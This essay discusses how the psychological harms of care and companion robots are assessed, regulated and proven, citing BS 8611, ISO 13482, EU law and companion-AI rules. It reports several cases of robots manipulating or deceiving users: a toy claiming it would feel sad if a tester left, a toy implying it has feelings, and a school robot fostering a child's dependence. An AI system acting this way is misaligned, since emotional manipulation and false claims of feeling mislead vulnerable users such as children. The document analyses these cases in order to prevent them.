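Winfield and Winkle demonstrate the method on RoboTed, an imaginary toy bear. It recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings and crawls. It has cameras for eyes and a chatbot that runs on remote servers. Parents can switch it to a child-minder mode, in which they watch, listen and speak through the bear.

For each hazard, Winfield and Winkle describe what could happen, rate its likelihood and propose a mitigation. BS 8611 adds a further step, which is to check whether the mitigation works. The last column below suggests such checks, which are not part of the original assessment:

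| Hazard | Possible harm | Likelihood | Mitigation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a function that makes RoboTed "sleep" | Compare family time with and without the function |
| Deception | Child believes that RoboTed has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings | Hold long conversations with it and count such phrases |
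| Child trusts it too much | She tells it a secret without knowing that her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices | Ask children in each mode who can hear them |
| Parents trust it too much | They rely on it to look after her | High | Remove child-minder mode | Confirm that nobody can connect remotely |
| Uncanny valley | Child is afraid of it | Low | Use a cartoon voice and involve children in early trials | Watch how children react |
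| Weak security | Hackers control its cameras and movements | High | Strong encryption and passwords | Pay specialists to try to break in |
| No data log | Nobody can find out why an accident happened | High | Store the last few hours of data inside the toy | Stage an accident and reconstruct it from the log |

The deception row shows why one round of assessment is not enough. Winfield and Winkle would stop RoboTed from saying "I like you" or "Why are you sad?". The first is a false claim about the toy's feelings, but the second is also a question a kind adult might ask. A toy that avoids the subject could fail as Gabbo did when it changed the topic after a child said she was sad. The designers would then have to record that failure as a new hazard and look for a better response.

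The sleep function has a similar problem. If RoboTed says it "needs to sleep now", it claims a need it does not have, which makes the deception worse. It could instead say that playtime is over. Winfield and Winkle expect teams to repeat the assessment throughout a product's life, and a second round should catch conflicts like this.

The most valuable result is the proposal to remove child-minder mode. Winfield and Winkle consider the risk of parents relying on it to be unacceptable. Removing it would also end the child's confusion about who is listening, which is another of the high risks. But parents might well buy the toy for this feature, and a voluntary guide cannot stop a company from selling it.

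The ratings are the weakest part because they measure only likelihood. Tripping over the bear is rated medium, and so is a battery overheating or catching fire. A separate rating for severity would help. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust. They recommend involving users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, along with psychologists or social scientists.

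### Does ISO 13482 cover mental stress?

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots and, unlike BS 8611, contains requirements. Its 2014 edition covers robots that do household tasks, physically assist people or carry them, but excludes toys and medical devices. BSI tells consumers that the standard does not cover ethical issues, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) likewise describes the standard's hazards as safety rather than ethical hazards.

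The boundary is less clear than this suggests. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) has a clause on hazards due to "stress, posture and usage". Another clause covers people's lack of awareness of robots, which fairly describes the incident in Macau. But according to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions existed when it appeared, so it is very unlikely that experts had a complete set for fear.

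The planned revision gives the subject more prominence. A draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate parts on cybersecurity and data privacy and on "Mental stress". The latter takes up about one of the draft's more than 120 pages.

ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still showed it in the approval phase. In early August, the Serbian standards catalogue also listed ISO's 2014 edition as the published one. A manufacturer can therefore prepare for the new edition but cannot yet claim to meet it as a published standard.

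### What EU law requires

Four European Union laws cover much of what this standard and BS 8611 leave voluntary:

| Law | Relevant subject | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Psychological stress from a machine | From 20 January 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health | To products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
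| AI Act (2024/1689) | Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | These bans since 2 February 2025 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (2016/679) | Data protection by design and by default | Since 25 May 2018 |

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must eliminate the physical and psychological stress that a machine causes its operator, or reduce it to the minimum possible. The 2006 directive it replaces had a similar duty. The regulation adds that machines that act autonomously and whose behaviour can evolve must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way that operators understand. A robot like Hobbit, which drove out of its dock without explanation, would have trouble meeting this requirement.

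Another clause, on moving parts, requires manufacturers to adapt protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to situations in which people share a space with the machine or interact with it. This is the closest EU law comes to addressing the stress studied in experiments with approaching robots, but the clause sets no distances or speeds.

The general duty to reduce stress protects the "operator", which includes anyone who operates, cleans, repairs or moves a machine. The woman in Macau was not an operator. A resident washed by a robot may have more reason to be stressed than anyone who operates it, but it is debatable whether she counts as an operator herself.

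Standards can fill in some of the detail. If the EU officially recognises a standard for this purpose, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, so the delay in publishing the standard matters to companies preparing for January 2027.

The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

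Miko 3, the toy that claimed it would feel very sad if a tester left, shows how high this threshold is. If a child hears this, plays for ten more minutes and then has her dinner, significant harm would be hard to show. The case would be stronger if the toy did this every evening for a year.

The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This requirement does not cover the opposite deception, in which somebody believes she is alone with a machine while a remote worker watches through its cameras.

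The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to build privacy into their processing of personal data from the start. By default, they may process only the data they need for each specific purpose. A company that needs to know whether a robot detected a fall should therefore not also collect the video unless it has a separate, lawful reason.

The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data. A manufacturer that stores recordings on its own servers is clearly covered. If all data stays inside the robot, the law encourages the manufacturer to follow privacy by design but may not require it. The law also exempts purely personal or household activity, so a daughter who looks around her mother's flat through a robot may be exempt, even if her mother objects.

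### Rules for artificial companions in California and China

Compliance with EU law mostly depends on whether a system caused harm or whether enough care was taken. Newer rules on artificial companions also require specific features, which are easier to check.

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain such a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law would probably cover a talking robot that remembers its user and asks every morning how she slept.

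If a reasonable person could mistake the system for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows that the user is a child, the system must by default suggest a break and repeat that it is not human at least every three hours, which a tester can check by timing the reminders. This requirement does not cover the lonely adults who seem to gain most from companion robots.

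Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, even if their actual loss is smaller. This helps people who have clearly been harmed but would struggle to put a dollar amount on the harm.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 was unusually specific about dependence, though details may have changed before the final version. Under the draft, providers:

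- could not make it a design goal to replace users' social contact or cause addiction;
- had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use;
- had to offer an easy way to leave the conversation;
- had to help older users name an emergency contact;
- could not imitate an older user's relatives;
- had to handle the end of a service properly, for instance by giving notice.

The last point would have been relevant to the children whose Moxie robots were about to stop working. The ban on imitating relatives is harder to judge. It could keep a confused widow from mistaking a machine for her son, but it would also prevent a widow who understands that it is a machine from choosing to talk to it.

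### Why psychological harm is hard to prove

The people these rules fail to protect may want compensation. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an imaginary primary school to show how difficult it could be to get. The school puts a robot in each class to help autistic children with their social skills. The robot is about 1.3 metres tall, recognises speech and emotions, and adapts to each child. During free time, any child may use it.

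In one scenario, a child who is not autistic plays with the robot regularly. The robot tries to keep him comfortable and learns what he likes, and he adapts to it. He comes to prefer it to other people and may develop an addiction or depression. This could happen even if the robot works exactly as its designers intended.

His family could bring claims against the robot's manufacturer, the makers of its AI components, the provider of its teaching software or the company that runs the service. A claim against the school would probably fail, because the robot was supposed to work without a teacher. Under product liability law, the family must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under ordinary negligence law, they must instead prove that carelessness caused the damage.

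In another scenario, the same robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and hits her. An expert may be able to look up that moment in the robot's records and see whether she was on the list of detected objects. The boy's depression has no single moment to look up, so an expert might have to go through months of conversations and then show that the robot caused it, rather than trouble at home or bullying by other children.

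The company could also argue that it could not have foreseen how the robot would change in that classroom. BS 8611 addresses this problem by recommending that designers and operators make such changes identifiable in each robot, since identical machines can learn different things.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the law should make it easier for victims to prove their case. The new Product Liability Directive does this in several ways:

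- It explicitly covers software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.
- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company does not disclose it, or the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the damage, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

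The company can rebut these presumptions, and the family still needs evidence that the robot probably harmed the boy. Disclosure helps only if the records exist. RoboTed's log would keep only the last few hours, which is good for privacy and would help after a fall, but would not help with a harm that develops over a school year.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. A boy with diagnosed depression could qualify, but one who has merely stopped playing with his friends probably could not. The Hobbit user who no longer felt safe probably could not either, unless her fear had become an illness.

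Prevention may work better in this case. The robot recognises emotions, and the AI Act now bans systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The school might argue that supporting autistic children is a medical reason, but it would find it much harder to justify using emotion recognition on everyone else at break time.

### Building an argument that a robot is acceptable

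A company that complies with laws and standards produces separate documents, such as a risk assessment, test results and a privacy review. An assurance case connects them in one structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers have long used such cases for safety, and Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform.

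*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. Its template, developed at the University of York, starts with the claim that using a particular system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended setting. "Acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system.

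Four principles support the claim, and a fifth, transparency, supplies the information needed to judge the others:

- **Beneficence:** the people it is meant to help really benefit.
- **Non-maleficence:** it causes no unjustified harm, including psychological harm and invasions of privacy.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** it does not unduly restrict people's control over their lives. Dignity and consent belong here.
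- **Justice:** benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

Dutifulness has no heading of its own, but it matters for beneficence because Porter and colleagues require benefits that people get or can realistically expect. A robot meant to find lost glasses would have a weak case if it missed them half the time, however gentle it was.

Their worked example is a robot taxi service. Applied to the woman who lives alone, one branch of the argument could look like this:

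1. Using this robot in her flat is ethically acceptable.
2. To support this, it must cause her no unjustified harm.
3. One hazard is that it frightens her when it approaches. The team has to show that it has managed this hazard.
4. It therefore has to identify the kind of harm, how likely it is and how severe it would be.
5. It also has to show that somebody will keep monitoring the hazard for as long as she has the robot.

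Each branch has to end in evidence rather than a promise to "take user well-being seriously". For likelihood, the evidence could be a trial in which people her age were able to stop the robot as it approached. For severity, it could be interviews with users and a clinician's assessment. For monitoring, the company could name the person who will call her every month and specify how many frights would lead it to change or remove the robot.

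The autonomy branch covers whether the robot pressures or deceives her, whether she has given informed consent and whether she can physically stop it. A tester could check the last by having her try to reach the stop button from her bed.

The team then compares benefits and risks for everyone affected. Porter and colleagues rule out arrangements in which a group bears risks and gets no benefit. A home robot can easily create such an arrangement, because it may film the woman's visitors while helping only her. The team could solve this by having the robot switch its camera off when someone visits.

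Finally, specialists and the people affected discuss what remains, moving back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts. They adjust the plan until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues want vulnerable groups to take part and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the most powerful party from dominating. These safeguards matter because the company will usually have paid for the robot, the tests and the meeting.

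The method makes missing evidence easy to see but cannot supply it. According to Porter and colleagues, how to measure psychological harm and how much of it is tolerable are open research questions, and their 2022 paper does not include a completed case for a real system. A diagram could still rest on a questionnaire that five people answered after ten minutes, so a reader should start with the evidence at the bottom of the diagram.

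### What can each kind of evidence show?

BS 8611 names six ways to check a robot: user validation, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests. The robot that brings an older man his tea shows why a company needs more than one. Suppose it has to slow down as it approaches him, according to the speed cap that depends on distance:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
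|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | In the model of the robot, the software never orders a speed above the cap | Whether the sensor measures the distance correctly |
| Physical tests | The real robot kept to the cap in the rooms and lighting that testers tried | Whether it will do so in a room full of mirrors |
| User studies | These participants were comfortable with the cap | Whether a man with dementia would be |
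| Monitoring in use | He is still comfortable after six months | Whether the robot caused any change in his mood |

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case that a model allows, as the tools that search for clashing rules do. It is the best evidence that software never breaks a precise rule, but somebody has to write that rule first. In 2020, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues considered it impossible to turn written standards into specifications that such tools could check. Rule languages such as SLEEC have since made this easier for individual requirements, but no program can prove that a robot has reduced stress "to the minimum possible" until people agree on a number.

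Physical tests include the sensors, motors and floors that a model simplifies. They can reveal a failure nobody imagined, but they cover only the conditions that testers try, and finding rare failures takes thousands of trials. They also show what a robot did, but not necessarily why. A robot may stay out of an occupied bathroom because it is following a privacy rule or because it mistook the bath mat for an obstacle, and in the second case it will go in once somebody moves the mat. BS 8611 therefore recommends examining the reasons for a robot's decisions as well as its actions.

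Only in user studies, among these methods, do researchers ask people directly how a robot makes them feel. A proof about software cannot establish that a bath was dignified. But study participants may be younger, healthier or more curious than the eventual users, and most studies are too short to detect dependence.

Monitoring can detect slow harms, such as the harm to the boy at school, but only after they have begun. It also needs data about people's lives, so a company could end up invading their privacy to prove that it protects their well-being. A monthly conversation with the user, and with a relative if she agrees, would expose less of her private life than continuous recording and might well help detect more harm.
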